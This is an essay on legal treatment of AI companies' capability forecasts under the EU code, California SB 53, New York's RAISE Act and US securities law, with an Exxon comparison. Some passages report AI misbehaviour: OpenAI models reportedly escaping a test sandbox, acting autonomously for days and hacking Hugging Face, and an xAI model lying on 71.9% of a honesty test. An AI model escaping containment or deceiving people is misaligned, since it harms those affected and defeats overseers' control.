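The date when a company expects to reach its next tier can depend heavily on its trend forecasts. Suppose a company thinks that tier requires ten times as much effective compute as its best model used. At 9-fold annual growth, the rate in Anthropic's example of a normal year, reaching it would take a little over 12 months. At 4-fold growth, it would take about 20 months. The requirement to justify the estimate is useful because a company that published only "20 months" would omit its most important assumption, the growth rate.

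The code also requires companies to use their best efforts to gather evidence for these estimates after they release a model. If customers find that a model can do something its developer's tests missed, the next tier may be closer than the developer thought.

Each company must review its framework at least once a year after releasing a model, and sooner if it has good reason to think the framework is no longer adequate. It must log how and why it changed the framework, and give the AI Office the unredacted updated version within five business days of approving it. If a company moves its forecast back by a year, the regulator should therefore get an explanation, but would still have to judge whether to believe it.

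### What a good entry could look like

METR, the nonprofit that reviewed Anthropic's risk reports, has written a sample framework that companies can copy. *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) includes a short form for each risk, with spaces for the dates at the 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles, which METR leaves blank, and for a justification, the assumptions and the uncertainties.

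Here is how a smaller developer might fill it in. METR's sample tier for cyberattacks starts when a model succeeds half the time at hacking challenges that would take a typical expert eight hours. The leading developers are surely past this by now. Suppose the smaller developer's best model succeeds half the time at two-hour challenges, and the length of challenge its models can solve has been doubling every four months. Getting from two hours to eight takes two doublings, or eight months. It would take six months if each doubling took three, and fourteen if each took seven.

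| Part of the form | Invented entry |
|---|---|
| 10% chance of exceeding the current tier | Within 6 months |
| 50% chance | Within 8 months |
| 90% chance | Within 14 months |
| Justification | Results from the developer's last five models |
| Assumptions | The trend continues, and new computing power arrives on schedule |
| Uncertainties | Tests may miss abilities that better tools would bring out |

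An entry like this takes up less than a page. The AI Office could later ask for the five test results, check whether they support a four-month doubling time, and compare the forecast with what happened.

The sample framework also lists safeguards for the tier. Before *developing* such a model, the company must have security that would stop most malicious attackers from stealing it. If this takes another 12 months, the developer's own forecast implies a 50% to 90% chance that the ability arrives first. But the form has no row for how long the safeguard will take, because the code doesn't require that estimate. Adding one would make it obvious that the ability could arrive before the safeguard.

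In the November 2025 revision of its sample policy, METR states that it doesn't believe the sample is state of the art or reduces risks to acceptable levels. The sample is still a good guide to the format, and the revision kept the section on timelines.

### What happens as the date gets closer

The forecast doesn't require a company to do anything by the date it gives. The framework must describe which safeguards the company would need "once each systemic risk tier is reached", so reaching a tier triggers the duty. Other parts of the code do require companies to look ahead.

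| Part of the code | How far ahead it looks | What the company must do |
|---|---|---|
| Measure 1.1 | Until the next tier | Estimate the date and justify it |
| Measure 1.3 | 12 months | Review whether its framework is adequate for the models it expects |
| Measure 4.2 | "Soon" | Make sure a model's risks are and will remain acceptable before going ahead |
| Measure 6.1 | Not specified | Set a security goal that takes expected abilities into account |
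| Measure 7.3 | Six months | Describe its development plans, how future models may differ, and any new safeguards it intends to use |

Measure 4.2 comes closest to a duty triggered by a forecast. A company must act if a model's risks are unacceptable or if the company can reasonably foresee that they will soon become unacceptable, but the code doesn't define "soon". The measure also concerns the risks of a particular model, so it doesn't clearly require a company to start a year-long security project for a model it hasn't begun to train.

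The AI Office could try to connect these measures without a new law. At each annual review, it could ask how long the safeguards for the next tier will take and compare the answer with the company's forecast. If the safeguards would be late, it could ask the company for a plan. A company might object that the code never mentions lead time. But Samwald and colleagues also wrote that every measure should be interpreted in light of the goal of assessing and reducing systemic risks, and estimating a date seems to do little for that goal if nobody uses the estimate to prepare.

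The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) already provides this kind of detailed interpretation for another part of the chapter. It covers who within a company should manage systemic risk and includes a checklist. A similar report on forecasts could specify which probabilities to give and add the missing row for safeguards.

### What the signatories have published

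A company can meet the forecasting requirement without telling the public anything. It has to publish a summary of its framework only where this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks, and it can remove sensitive commercial information. CSET criticized the chapter for this lack of transparency. A company might well call the date it expects the next big jump in its models commercially sensitive.

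OpenAI, for example, describes its *Frontier Governance Framework* as the public summary of its EU framework. If a summary like this lacks a date, the company may still have given one to the AI Office.

The dates that Anthropic and OpenAI have published elsewhere fall short of what the code asks for:

| | Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* | OpenAI's research goal |
|---|---|---|
| What it covers | AI that automates or greatly speeds up research | An automated AI researcher |
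| Date | "As soon as early 2027" | March 2028 |
| Probability | None, though Anthropic calls it "plausible" | None |
| Connection to the company's safety thresholds | Close to its threshold for automated research | Not stated |

Both dates are about automating research, so neither is a forecast of when models will reach the next tier for biological weapons or manipulation. Jack Clark's forecast for the end of 2028 does include a probability, but the forecast is his own, not Anthropic's.

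More disclosure wouldn't help much if the entries were vague. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) graded the frameworks of twelve developers and found commitments so loose that it was hard to tell whether companies had kept them. A company that adopted the best existing practice in every area would have scored 54%, three times the median.

### The plan to survey companies twice a year

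The AI Office chairs a Signatory Taskforce, where companies that have signed the code discuss how to apply it. On March 27, 2026, the Taskforce considered a proposal for providers to answer a set of forecasting questions twice a year. The plan was to combine the answers and make them anonymous. Signatories asked how often they would need to respond and how their answers would relate to compliance.

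The AI Office doesn't appear to have announced a decision on the survey since. The Taskforce met again on July 17, and CADE's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations* mentions none. At the meeting, the AI Office discussed how data on model use could help companies assess risk. It also warned companies that clauses letting them change their safety approach when a competitor releases something dangerous should be used only in exceptional circumstances.

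*The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the AI Office also presented a review of AI capabilities, incidents and the automation of AI research to an advisory group in November. But a regulator's review of what AI can do now does not replace asking developers what they expect next.

Good forecasts take work, so the signatories' question about frequency is fair, but even two surveys a year could miss important changes. Between mid-July and November 10, for example, Anthropic went from judging that its progress had not yet doubled to expecting that it would. If the surveys had been in July and January, the AI Office would have had an outdated answer for two months. A better rule would combine regular surveys with a duty to report any large change promptly.

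The question about compliance is harder. If the AI Office can use an answer against the company that gave it, the company's lawyers will probably write the answer. If it can't, the company has little reason to try hard to get the answer right.

### Anonymous forecasts and named ones

Anonymity should make companies more candid. A developer may not want rivals to know that it expects a breakthrough in six months, or investors to know that it doesn't expect one for three years. It may also worry that a frank answer will look bad after an accident. These worries mostly go away if nobody can trace the answer to the developer.

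A survey also lets the AI Office ask every company the same question. Each company defines its own risk tiers, so the estimates in their frameworks are for different events and can't be meaningfully averaged. In a survey, the AI Office could ask every company when it expects its models to be able to complete a specified hacking task.

Suppose five companies give median estimates of 6, 10, 12, 30 and 36 months for such a task. The middle estimate, 12 months, would help a government decide when hospitals need stronger network security. But the danger begins when the first company reaches that capability, perhaps in six months, so the AI Office should also publish the earliest estimate, or at least the full range.

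The AI Office also needs to know which company gave that answer. If the company that answered six months has no safeguards ready and the other four do, the AI Office can't tell from a combined figure where to send its inspectors. It also can't use an anonymous survey to trigger a safeguard deadline for a particular company or to check how accurate that company's past forecasts were.

Anonymity may not work well with so few leading developers. If one company's executives constantly predict rapid progress, people will guess that it gave the six-month answer. The AI Office could prevent this by withholding the most extreme forecasts, but that would leave out the most important one.

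The combined figure could also make individual forecasts worse. The code lets companies use joint surveys and forecasts in their own estimates, which is sensible because a group often forecasts better than one of its members. But a company knows its own plans, so it shouldn't replace its own forecast with an industry average. If the company that forecast six months adopted the 12-month figure in its framework, it could plan for six more months than it expects to have.

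A better arrangement would be for the AI Office to know who gave each answer but publish only the combined results at first. It could release the individual forecasts once their dates had passed, when they would be less useful to competitors. Companies would lose some privacy, but they would build up a public record of accuracy, and the regulator could act on a worrying answer immediately.

The Code of Practice gives companies some protection for honest mistakes by specifying that what they tell the AI Office about future developments is "subject to change". That makes sense, because punishing every wrong forecast would encourage companies to give ranges so wide that they could never be wrong. Wrong forecasts should still affect planning, though. The code requires a safety margin in decisions about risk, and companies must consider, among other things, how accurate similar assessments have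 been. A company that keeps reaching its tiers earlier than it predicted should leave a larger margin next time.

### When a company gives two different dates

An AI company could give the public a date of 2027 for some dangerous ability and give the AI Office an estimate of 2030 without being dishonest. The public statement might say "as soon as 2027", meaning a 10% chance by then, while the company's framework gives the date at which the chance reaches 50%. The two statements might also refer to different abilities. For example, the public one might be about "an automated researcher", which may not match any of the capability tiers in the company's framework.

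The AI Office can settle whether a company's two forecasts of the same ability conflict by asking for the full probability distribution and which tier the public statement refers to. If they do conflict, the company's justification for the later forecast should explain why the earlier one is wrong. The AI Office could also request the internal plans behind both dates. A company that has ordered chips and hired staff on the assumption that the ability will arrive in 2027 will find it hard to defend a forecast of 2030.

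A company currently has only a modest reason to give the AI Office a late date in its forecast, because an early date doesn't start any safeguard deadline. A late date mainly spares the company awkward questions and makes it easier to argue that its risks won't become unacceptable "soon". If the EU tied a safeguard deadline to the forecast, the company would have a much stronger reason to give a late date.

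The legal consequences depend on how the company provided the estimate. A wrong forecast doesn't by itself break the Act. A signatory that gives a poorly supported forecast has failed to follow a voluntary code, which weakens its claim to comply with the law. But the Act allows the Commission to fine a company for supplying misleading information in response to a formal request. The AI Office would therefore be in a stronger position if it formally asked about the discrepancy and got an answer it could check.

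Outsiders can't make this comparison for the AI Office, because they may see only the public date. The Office must protect confidential information, but it could still require the company to correct its framework. Until the Office knows which date is right, it should use the earlier one for planning safeguards. If the company thinks that is too cautious, it can provide evidence for the later date.

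## California and New York: laws that enforce a company's published safety plan

California and New York laws make a large developer follow the safety plan it has published, but don't require it to forecast anything. The EU code does call for companies to forecast a date, though it doesn't attach a safeguard to that date.

### What the two laws require

California's law, SB 53, took effect on January 1, 2026. It covers "frontier developers", which have trained or begun training a model using more than 10²⁶ calculations, ten times the EU's threshold (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). Most duties apply only to *large* frontier developers, which together with their affiliates had revenue above $500 million in the previous year.

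A large frontier developer must write, publish and comply with a frontier safety framework. The framework has to describe how the company sets its capability thresholds, which safeguards it applies after assessing a model against them, and how it manages risks from models that only its own staff use. The law lets the company choose its own thresholds and safeguards. With each new frontier model, the company must also publish a summary of its catastrophic risk assessments.

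SB 53 defines *catastrophic risk* as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model that gives expert-level help with weapons of mass destruction, commits a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evades control.

Frontier developers may not make a "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk from their models or about how they manage it. Large developers also may not mislead people about whether they are following their frameworks. There is an exception for statements made in good faith that were reasonable under the circumstances. Both conditions must hold, so the exception doesn't cover a statement that an executive sincerely believed but made while ignoring the evidence.

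Only the state's attorney general can sue for the penalty, which is at most $1 million per violation. The penalty applies only to large developers, so a smaller developer that breaks the ban on false statements does not face this fine.

New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* repeats most of this almost word for word, including the good-faith exception. The governor signed the final amendment on March 27, 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, and the law takes effect on January 1, 2027. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* explains that the amendment also cut the maximum penalties, which had been $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones.

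| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|
| In effect from | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 |
| Who can sue for penalties | Attorney general | Attorney general |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
| Usual deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days | 72 hours |
| Can an agency add reporting duties? | The act gives no general power to do so | Yes |

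The last row could matter most for forecasts. A new office in New York's Department of Financial Services can write rules to implement the act and may consider additional reporting requirements that would improve safety and transparency. It could try to use this power to make developers report when they expect to cross their next threshold and how long the matching safeguard will take to build.

### When a forecast falls under these laws

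For now, companies make forecasts voluntarily, and a forecast's legal effect depends on where it appears and what it is about.

If a company's framework promises that a safeguard will be ready by the date when the company sees a 10% chance of needing it, the attorney general can enforce that promise, and the company's own forecast sets the deadline. A prediction without such a promise creates no duty, because a company cannot "comply" with a prediction.

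Reports on individual models also contain forecasts. In its November 2025 report on *GPT-5.1-Codex-Max*, OpenAI wrote that it expected models "to cross the High cybersecurity threshold in the near future". It had good evidence for this, since its models' score on a set of hacking challenges had risen from 27% in August to 76% in November, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Enhances Defensive Models to Mitigate Cyber-Threats*. SB 53 wasn't yet in effect, but a similar sentence today could well count as a statement about catastrophic risk.

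An executive's interview can count too, since the ban on misleading statements isn't limited to a particular kind of document. The attorney general would have to show that the executive was speaking for the company and that the forecast was about catastrophic risk. OpenAI's March 2028 date for an automated AI researcher probably doesn't qualify on its own, because automated research isn't one of the listed dangers. An assurance that the company's models couldn't help anyone build a biological weapon before 2030 would be a much clearer case.

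Even then, the company could argue that a prediction about a model that doesn't exist yet isn't about its "frontier models", because SB 53 defines a frontier model as one that "was trained" with enough computing power. The attorney general could reply that a reassuring forecast is also a statement about how the company manages risk. I expect this reply to work better when the company has used the forecast to justify postponing a safeguard.

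The good-faith exception protects an honest forecast made on reasonable grounds, even if it turns out wrong, but not a forecast that the company's internal plans contradict.

### A plan the company can rewrite

Both laws require a large developer to review its framework at least once a year and to publish any material change, with a justification, within 30 days. Neither requires the new version to be as strong as the old one, so a company that expects to miss one of its own safeguard requirements can delete that requirement beforehand.

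Because the company has 30 days to publish a changed plan, it may be able to weaken its plan, release a model the next day, and publish the new plan a few weeks later. The attorney general could argue that the company has to follow whichever plan is on its website, but the statutes don't clearly settle this.

Companies can also keep their stronger promises out of the legal document. Gallagher describes in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* how Anthropic published a separate, much thinner framework for SB 53 just before the law took effect. That left its Responsible Scaling Policy voluntary in February 2026, when the company dropped its promise to stop. OpenAI likewise has its *Frontier Governance Framework* for legal purposes and describes its older *Preparedness Framework* as including practices that "go beyond current legal requirements" (OpenAI, 2026).

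This separation might not fully protect them. SB 53 defines a framework broadly, as documented protocols for managing catastrophic risks, so the attorney general could argue that the voluntary policy also counts as one. Even if it doesn't, a company that falsely claims to follow that policy has made a misleading statement about how it manages risk.

Gallagher cites the policy writer Dean Ball, who considers the flexibility of letting companies write their own plans arguably a strength, because the technology changes too fast for legislators to set good technical standards. Ball is probably right about the standards. But a legislature could let a company set its own standards and still restrict when the company may weaken them, for example by barring it from applying a weaker plan to any model already in training.

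### The GPT-5.3-Codex complaint

Within six weeks of SB 53 taking effect, the Midas Project, a group that tracks AI companies' safety promises, accused OpenAI of violating the law. The complaint concerned GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that OpenAI released in early February 2026. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) says the company was treating a model as High in cybersecurity for the first time, because it couldn't rule out that the model had reached that level. This fulfilled the forecast OpenAI had made about three months earlier, in November.

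The *Preparedness Framework* requires several safeguards for a model that is High in cybersecurity. One is protection "against misalignment" for "large-scale internal deployment", which means guarding against a model that deceives or sabotages the company while its staff are using it. OpenAI lists no exception to this requirement. However, in the neighboring column, which explains the danger, OpenAI describes what such a model could do "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy. Long-range autonomy is the ability to carry out a long series of actions, such as a cyberattack, without human direction.

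OpenAI argued that the safeguards were needed only for a model with both abilities. It called its wording "ambiguous" and promised to clarify it in future versions. A spokesperson said the company was confident it had complied with SB 53 (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*). The Midas Project replied that OpenAI should have clarified any unclear rule before the release.

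I think the Midas Project's reading is better. The condition about autonomy appears in the explanation of the risk, not in the requirement. The framework already calls elsewhere for a report on misalignment safeguards when a model has long-range autonomy and is High in any category, so on OpenAI's reading the cybersecurity requirement would add little. OpenAI's best point is that the explanation gives no other reason for these particular safeguards.

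OpenAI's reading also holds only if GPT-5.3-Codex lacked long-range autonomy, and the company admitted that it had no robust test for this. It relied on substitute tests and its staff's judgment. Its system card reports that US government testers saw the model still making progress on difficult hacking tasks after tens of hours. This makes it hard to rule out that the model could run a whole attack alone, though it doesn't prove that it could. Mowshowitz, in *ChatGPT-5.3-Codex Is Also Good At Coding*, objects that OpenAI should have assumed the model had long-range autonomy until tests showed otherwise, as it did with hacking ability.

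Holden Karnofsky, who helped design Anthropic's original policy, said the policy's rules had created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities", though he doesn't believe the company made unreasonable calls. Legal penalties for missing safeguards add to that pressure.

OpenAI also failed to prepare adequately. It had publicly and correctly predicted the crossing, and had been monitoring internal use for five months. But the monitoring checked the model's actions only afterwards, and OpenAI conceded in the system card that it would not have been adequate for a formal report on internal safeguards. SB 53 can penalize a company for lacking a safeguard its plan requires, but not for starting work on it too late.

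The attorney general's office told Nolan that it couldn't confirm or deny any investigation, and it doesn't appear to have announced a finding on the complaint since. OpenAI's defense became harder to use again after its models hacked Hugging Face in July. Those models had reportedly operated on their own for days, so the Midas Project's founder asked where the safeguards were now in *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has...* (Nolan, 2026).

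SB 53 didn't require OpenAI to report the July hack. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* explains that the reporting duty covers only incidents that injure or kill someone or cause catastrophic harm, and excludes the kind of test OpenAI was running. California still investigated, and in November it sued OpenAI, alleging that the company misled and endangered the public by knowingly developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards, according to the California Attorney General's *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026). Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit* (2026) reports that the state also calls the company a public nuisance, which is a much older kind of claim than anything in SB 53. The suit is about cybersecurity incidents, so it does not officially answer the February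 complaint.

Even a clear violation would cost a company little. Mowshowitz writes that he wouldn't delay a release by a day just to avoid the fines. When Gallagher wrote, Anthropic was reportedly approaching $20 billion in annual revenue, or $1 million about every 26 minutes.

A more precise plan would be easier to enforce. In August 2025, Elon Musk's company xAI published a framework that barred it from deploying a model that lied more than half the time on a test called MASK. Gallagher notes that a week later xAI released a coding model that lied 71.9% of the time, and argued that the limit didn't apply to coding models. Under SB 53, the attorney general would have a fairly simple case against a company that broke a numerical limit like that, so a cautious lawyer has good reason to leave numbers out of the next framework.

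### Forecasts as evidence of negligence

Victims can't collect these penalties, and the RAISE Act expressly gives them no new right to sue. But both statutes preserve duties under other laws, so someone harmed by an AI system can still sue its developer for negligence. States can try negligence claims too. Florida included one in its June 2026 suit over ChatGPT, according to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026).

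To win, a plaintiff generally has to show that the developer owed them a duty of care, that it failed to take reasonable care, and that this failure caused their injury. The harm must also have been foreseeable, and a published forecast can help show that it was.

Foreseeing a danger doesn't settle what the company should have done about it. Carmakers can foresee that some buyers will crash, but they aren't negligent just for selling cars. In *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), Judge Learned Hand suggested comparing the burden of a precaution with the probability of the harm multiplied by its size. Courts don't apply this as a strict formula, but it shows that negligence depends on more than whether the company forecast the danger.

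Suppose a developer forecasts a 10% chance that its next model will be able to shut down hospital networks. Suppose also that a model with this ability would have a 2% chance of causing $1 billion in damage. The expected loss is 0.10 × 0.02 × $1 billion = $2 million, so a safeguard that halves the risk is worth $1 million. With the same forecast, leaving the safeguard out looks careless if it costs $300,000 but reasonable if it costs $5 million. With a forecast of 50%, the $5 million safeguard would break even.

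The Hugging Face hack illustrates both parts. Hugging Face wrote that the attack matched a scenario "the industry has been forecasting", which is good evidence that it was foreseeable. A lawsuit would still need to identify what OpenAI should have done differently. A letter from state attorneys general, published by the Iowa Attorney General (2026), suggests that OpenAI should have confirmed that its supposedly isolated test environment was isolated. Checking is a small burden compared with the possible damage, so this claim would be much stronger than one based only on OpenAI having foreseen the danger.

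Other cases will be harder because nobody knows which precaution would have worked. The law professor Gabriel Weil argues in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024) that if no one has solved alignment, a plaintiff may struggle to name a reasonable step that the developer neglected. Weil therefore favors strict liability for some AI harms, under which the developer pays even if it was careful. Forecasts would then matter much less in court, but the developer would have a strong reason to make accurate ones for its own use.

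### Would companies stop forecasting?

The main argument against using forecasts this way is that it would teach companies to keep quiet, which is also the main argument against grades based on forecasts. Mowshowitz makes a similar complaint about SB 53, which he thinks punishes OpenAI for making good commitments and for being honest about not meeting them.

Not publishing forecasts gives a company only limited protection in court. Courts ask what a reasonable developer in its position would have foreseen, so a plaintiff can use competitors' forecasts, published research and the company's own test results. Plaintiffs can also demand internal documents, so staff may stop writing forecasts down even for each other. That would be worse than not publishing them, because the safety team needs those forecasts to decide what to build.

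The law already handles a similar problem with repairs. If a landlord fixes a broken stair after someone falls, American courts generally don't let the injured person use the repair to prove negligence, partly because landlords might otherwise leave stairs broken. A legislature could protect forecasts in the same way, but that would exclude some of the best evidence that a company knew about a danger and ignored it. I would rather make forecasts compulsory, perhaps through New York's rulemaking power, so that a company couldn't avoid the evidence by staying silent. I would also let courts count it in a company's favor if it warned of a danger early and prepared seriously for it.

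## Securities law: liability for forecasts that mislead investors

American securities law has dealt for decades with the worry that liability will make companies stop forecasting. Until 1973, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US stock markets, kept forecasts out of companies' official filings. According to *Credibility of Management Forecasts* (2014), the agency doubted that market forces would make managers forecast truthfully, but investors wanted the information. In 1979, the SEC adopted a rule to protect managers from lawsuits over their forecasts.

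Congress added a stronger *safe harbor* in the Private Securities Litigation Reform Act of 1995. It shields certain *forward-looking statements* from private lawsuits if they meet set conditions. The U.S. Code's *Title 15—Commerce and Trade* defines these statements to include financial projections, management's plans for its products, statements about future performance, and the assumptions behind any of these. "We plan to sell an automated AI researcher by 2028" fits that definition easily. A bare prediction that somebody will build one by 2028 fits less clearly, unless the company has based a plan or a revenue projection on it.

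### Two ways into the safe harbor

An investor who sues for securities fraud normally has to show that the company knowingly or recklessly made a false or misleading statement about something important, and that the investor lost money as a result. When the statement is a forecast, the safe harbor gives the company two main defenses.

One defense is that the company identified the statement as forward-looking and attached "meaningful cautionary statements" about important factors that could make the forecast wrong. A good warning is specific, such as "We have not yet secured electricity for the data center that this forecast assumes," rather than "AI development is uncertain."

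Under the other defense, the company wins if the investor can't prove that an executive officer made or approved the forecast while actually knowing that it was false or misleading. Recklessness is not enough, though it can be when a company misstates a present fact.

A company needs only one of these defenses. Suppose a public company forecasts that its AI will automate most of its research by the end of 2028, and this doesn't happen.

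| Did the executives believe the forecast? | Warnings | Likely result of a private lawsuit |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Specific | The company wins on either defense |
| Yes | Boilerplate | The company wins, because it didn't know the forecast was false |
| No | Specific | The company may still win, because the warning defense doesn't mention belief |
| No | Boilerplate | The company can lose, if the investor can prove what the executives believed |

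The third row is disturbing because it means a company could publish a forecast it knows to be false and escape liability by including a meaningful warning. Courts have narrowed this loophole by holding that a warning isn't meaningful if it presents something that has already happened as only a possibility. If the company had already canceled the data center, a warning that construction "might be delayed" wouldn't protect it.

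Courts have also disagreed about how good a warning must be. In *Asher v. Baxter*, a federal appeals court let investors collect evidence on whether a company's warnings were adequate, unless those warnings had named the risk that came true. Some commentators feared that the decision would lead companies to stop forecasting. The law firm Paul, Weiss later concluded that fears of the safe harbor's end had not come true.

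The safe harbor covers only companies that already report regularly to the SEC, and it excludes statements made in connection with an initial public offering. It blocks only private lawsuits, so the SEC can still act against a company that the safe harbor protects from shareholder suits. It also creates no duty to update a forecast. If an AI company announced in January that it expected to reach a capability in 2028, then privately moved the date to 2031 in June, this statute wouldn't require it to tell anyone.

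### Why a failed forecast is not fraud

Congress designed the safe harbor to protect companies whose predictions turn out to be too optimistic, as Paul, Weiss (2002) explains. Part of the reason is that a rule treating every failed forecast as fraud would make almost every honest company that forecasts regularly liable. If a company makes ten unrelated forecasts and correctly estimates that each has a 70% chance of coming true, the chance that all ten come true is 0.7¹⁰, or about 3%.

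Venable's *Forward-Looking Statements* (2024), a law firm's guide for companies, describes shareholder suits over failed forecasts as routine. But the investor has to find something that was wrong with the forecast when the company made it, such as a conflict with an internal plan that assumed a different date.

Courts also disregard vague optimism, which lawyers call puffery. A misstatement can create liability only if it is *material*, meaning that a reasonable investor would probably consider it important in deciding what to do. "Our AI will transform science" is too vague for an investor to use in a calculation, so a court will usually dismiss a lawsuit based on it.

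Precise forecasts carry more legal risk than slogans. This makes sense for investors, who should not rely on a slogan when buying shares, but it is unfortunate for safety because regulators need precise forecasts.

### Unlikely events that are still important

A company might argue that an event was too unlikely for investors to care about. The Supreme Court dealt with this argument in a case against Basic Incorporated, which had publicly denied that it was discussing a merger while it was in talks with Combustion Engineering. Shareholders who had sold their shares before the merger became public sued because the denials had kept the price down.

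The U.S. Supreme Court's *Basic, Inc., et al. v. Levinson, et al* (1988) held that whether merger talks are material depends on how likely the merger is and how much it would matter to the company. NYU Law's *Basic Inc. v. Levinson* summarizes this as probability multiplied by magnitude. The Court spoke of balancing the two, so judges can use the multiplication as a guide but don't have to apply it as a formula.

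Suppose an AI company is worth $100 billion. It has a 90% chance of winning a contract that would add $100 million to its value, and a 5% chance that its next model will automate AI research, which would add $400 billion.

- The contract has an expected value of 0.90 × $100 million = $90 million, or about 0.1% of what the company is worth.
- The model has an expected value of 0.05 × $400 billion = $20 billion, or 20% of what the company is worth.

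The unlikely event matters over 200 times as much. If the company told investors that its next model had no chance of automating research, it couldn't defend the statement by saying that the real chance was only 5%.

However, a company does not have to disclose every material fact. Basic was sued because it denied the talks. If it had declined to comment, its shareholders would have had a much weaker case. Securities law requires companies to disclose many specific things, but it has no general rule that they must disclose everything an investor would like to know.

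### New York's case against ExxonMobil

The best-known attempt to punish a company for how it described its long-range assumptions failed. In 2018, the New York Attorney General sued ExxonMobil for allegedly deceiving investors about how it was planning for future climate regulation. The complaint in *People of the State of New York v. Exxon Mobil Corporation* (2018) accused Exxon of building a "Potemkin village" to create the illusion that it had fully accounted for this risk.

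The dispute was about two sets of numbers. Exxon expected governments to make carbon emissions more expensive, so its planners had to guess by how much. One team estimated a *proxy cost of carbon*, a single price per ton that represented the effect of every likely climate policy. Exxon used it to forecast world demand for oil and gas, and published its values for 2030 and 2040. Another team estimated *greenhouse gas (GHG) costs*, the charges a particular Exxon project would pay on its own emissions. Exxon kept those numbers private. The table combines figures from the court's decision and from the state's closing argument, which is attached to the New York Attorney General's *Exxon Mobil Corp. v. Healey* (2019).

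| Cost | What Exxon used it for | Amount per ton in developed countries |
|---|---|---|
| Proxy cost of carbon (public) | Forecasting world demand | About $60 in 2030 and $80 in 2040 |
| Default GHG cost (internal) | Estimating the costs of specific projects | Up to $40 |
| GHG cost for Alberta's oil sands (internal) | Estimating the costs of those projects | Under $5, held flat for decades |

Investors had been asking Exxon whether climate rules could leave it with oil fields that were too expensive to use. Exxon answered in two reports in March 2014, where it described the $80 figure and said it included carbon costs when it evaluated investments. The state argued that investors naturally took this to mean Exxon tested each project against costs rising to $80.

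According to the state, Exxon's planners did try the published figures in Alberta, found that they led to "massive GHG costs", and switched to the province's existing charges. The state estimated in its complaint that this left more than $25 billion of costs out of Exxon's projections for 14 oil sands projects. At one of them, Cold Lake, the planners had noted that a cost in line with the published figures would shorten the project's life by 28 years.

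New York lost on every claim after a twelve-day trial, even though it had big advantages over an ordinary shareholder. It sued under a state law, the Martin Act, which doesn't require proof that the company intended to deceive anyone or that anyone relied on what it said. The federal safe harbor was not an obstacle. The state had also spent three and a half years investigating and had obtained millions of pages of documents.

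In *People v Exxon Mobil Corp*, the trial judge, Barry Ostrager (2019), found that Exxon's statements weren't misleading. The two costs measured different things, and Exxon had written that it applied GHG costs to projects "where appropriate". If Alberta charged less than the default figure, its actual charge was a reasonable basis for estimating what a project there would pay.

Ostrager also found that the numbers weren't material. He thought no reasonable investor would make a decision based on speculative costs "20+ or 30+ years in the future" for projects that Exxon hadn't identified. That timeframe was a little generous to Exxon, because between 2013 and 2016, the year 2030 was 14 to 17 years away and 2040 was at most 27. Exxon had never published the details of how it evaluated its projects, so investors couldn't have used the figures in a calculation.

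The evidence from the market was weak as well. The state produced no investor who claimed that Exxon had misled them. Exxon's share price did not jump when the reports came out. A state expert put the higher carbon costs into 27 of Exxon's internal models, and the projects still had an average rate of return of 12.7%.

Rodger Reed, a Wells Fargo analyst, may have been the state's most useful witness on this point, though he ended up helping Exxon. He testified that he read the two reports about a year late and that they didn't change his view of the company. But in a footnote, Ostrager quotes one of Reed's research notes, which told clients that Exxon placed a proxy cost of $20 to $80 a ton on all its future developments and was therefore "ahead of the curve". So at least one professional seems to have understood Exxon the way the state said investors did. Ostrager answered that the misunderstanding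 shouldn't have affected Reed's overall analysis of the stock.

New York decided not to appeal, according to a 2020 letter from Exxon's lawyers at Paul, Weiss (*Exxon Mobil Corp. v. Healey*). One lawyer who advises energy companies told E&E News that the ruling "closes the door" to securities cases about proxy carbon costs (*N.Y. loses 'round one,' but fight against Big Oil isn't over*). That seems too strong, because a trial court's decision doesn't bind courts elsewhere, and the Massachusetts Attorney General had filed its own complaint, which included much the same claim. But any state that tries again will need better evidence that investors cared.

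### What Exxon's scientists knew

A different group of forecasts makes Exxon look much worse. *Assessing ExxonMobil's global warming projections* (Supran, Rahmstorf and Oreskes, 2023) examined how accurately the company's scientists had predicted climate change. It reviewed 32 internal documents and 72 scientific papers, and found 16 separate temperature projections dating from 1977 to 2003. Exxon's scientists had built or run the models behind 12 of them, usually with outside researchers, and had reproduced the other four, which came from third parties.

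Supran and his colleagues converted the old graphs into numbers and compared them with measured temperatures up to 2019. One test compared the predicted and actual warming per decade. The other compared the warming for a given increase in the heat trapped by greenhouse gases, so that a good climate model wouldn't fail just because its users guessed future emissions wrongly. A projection passed if it matched the measurements within the margin of error.

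Ten of the 16 projections, or 63%, passed the first test. Some documents contained high, middle and low versions of the same projection. When the researchers counted each graph or table only once, 10 of 12 passed, or 83%. On the second test, 75% passed by either count. Of the six projections that failed the first test, four predicted too little warming and two too much.

On average, the projections showed warming of 0.20°C per decade, give or take 0.04°C, which matched independent academic and government projections within the margin of error. The researchers also gave each projection a skill score, on which 100% is a perfect match and 0% is no better than assuming that temperatures won't change. Exxon's own models averaged 72% on the first test and 75% on the second. The predictions that NASA scientist James Hansen presented to Congress in 1988 scored between 38% and 66% on the first test.

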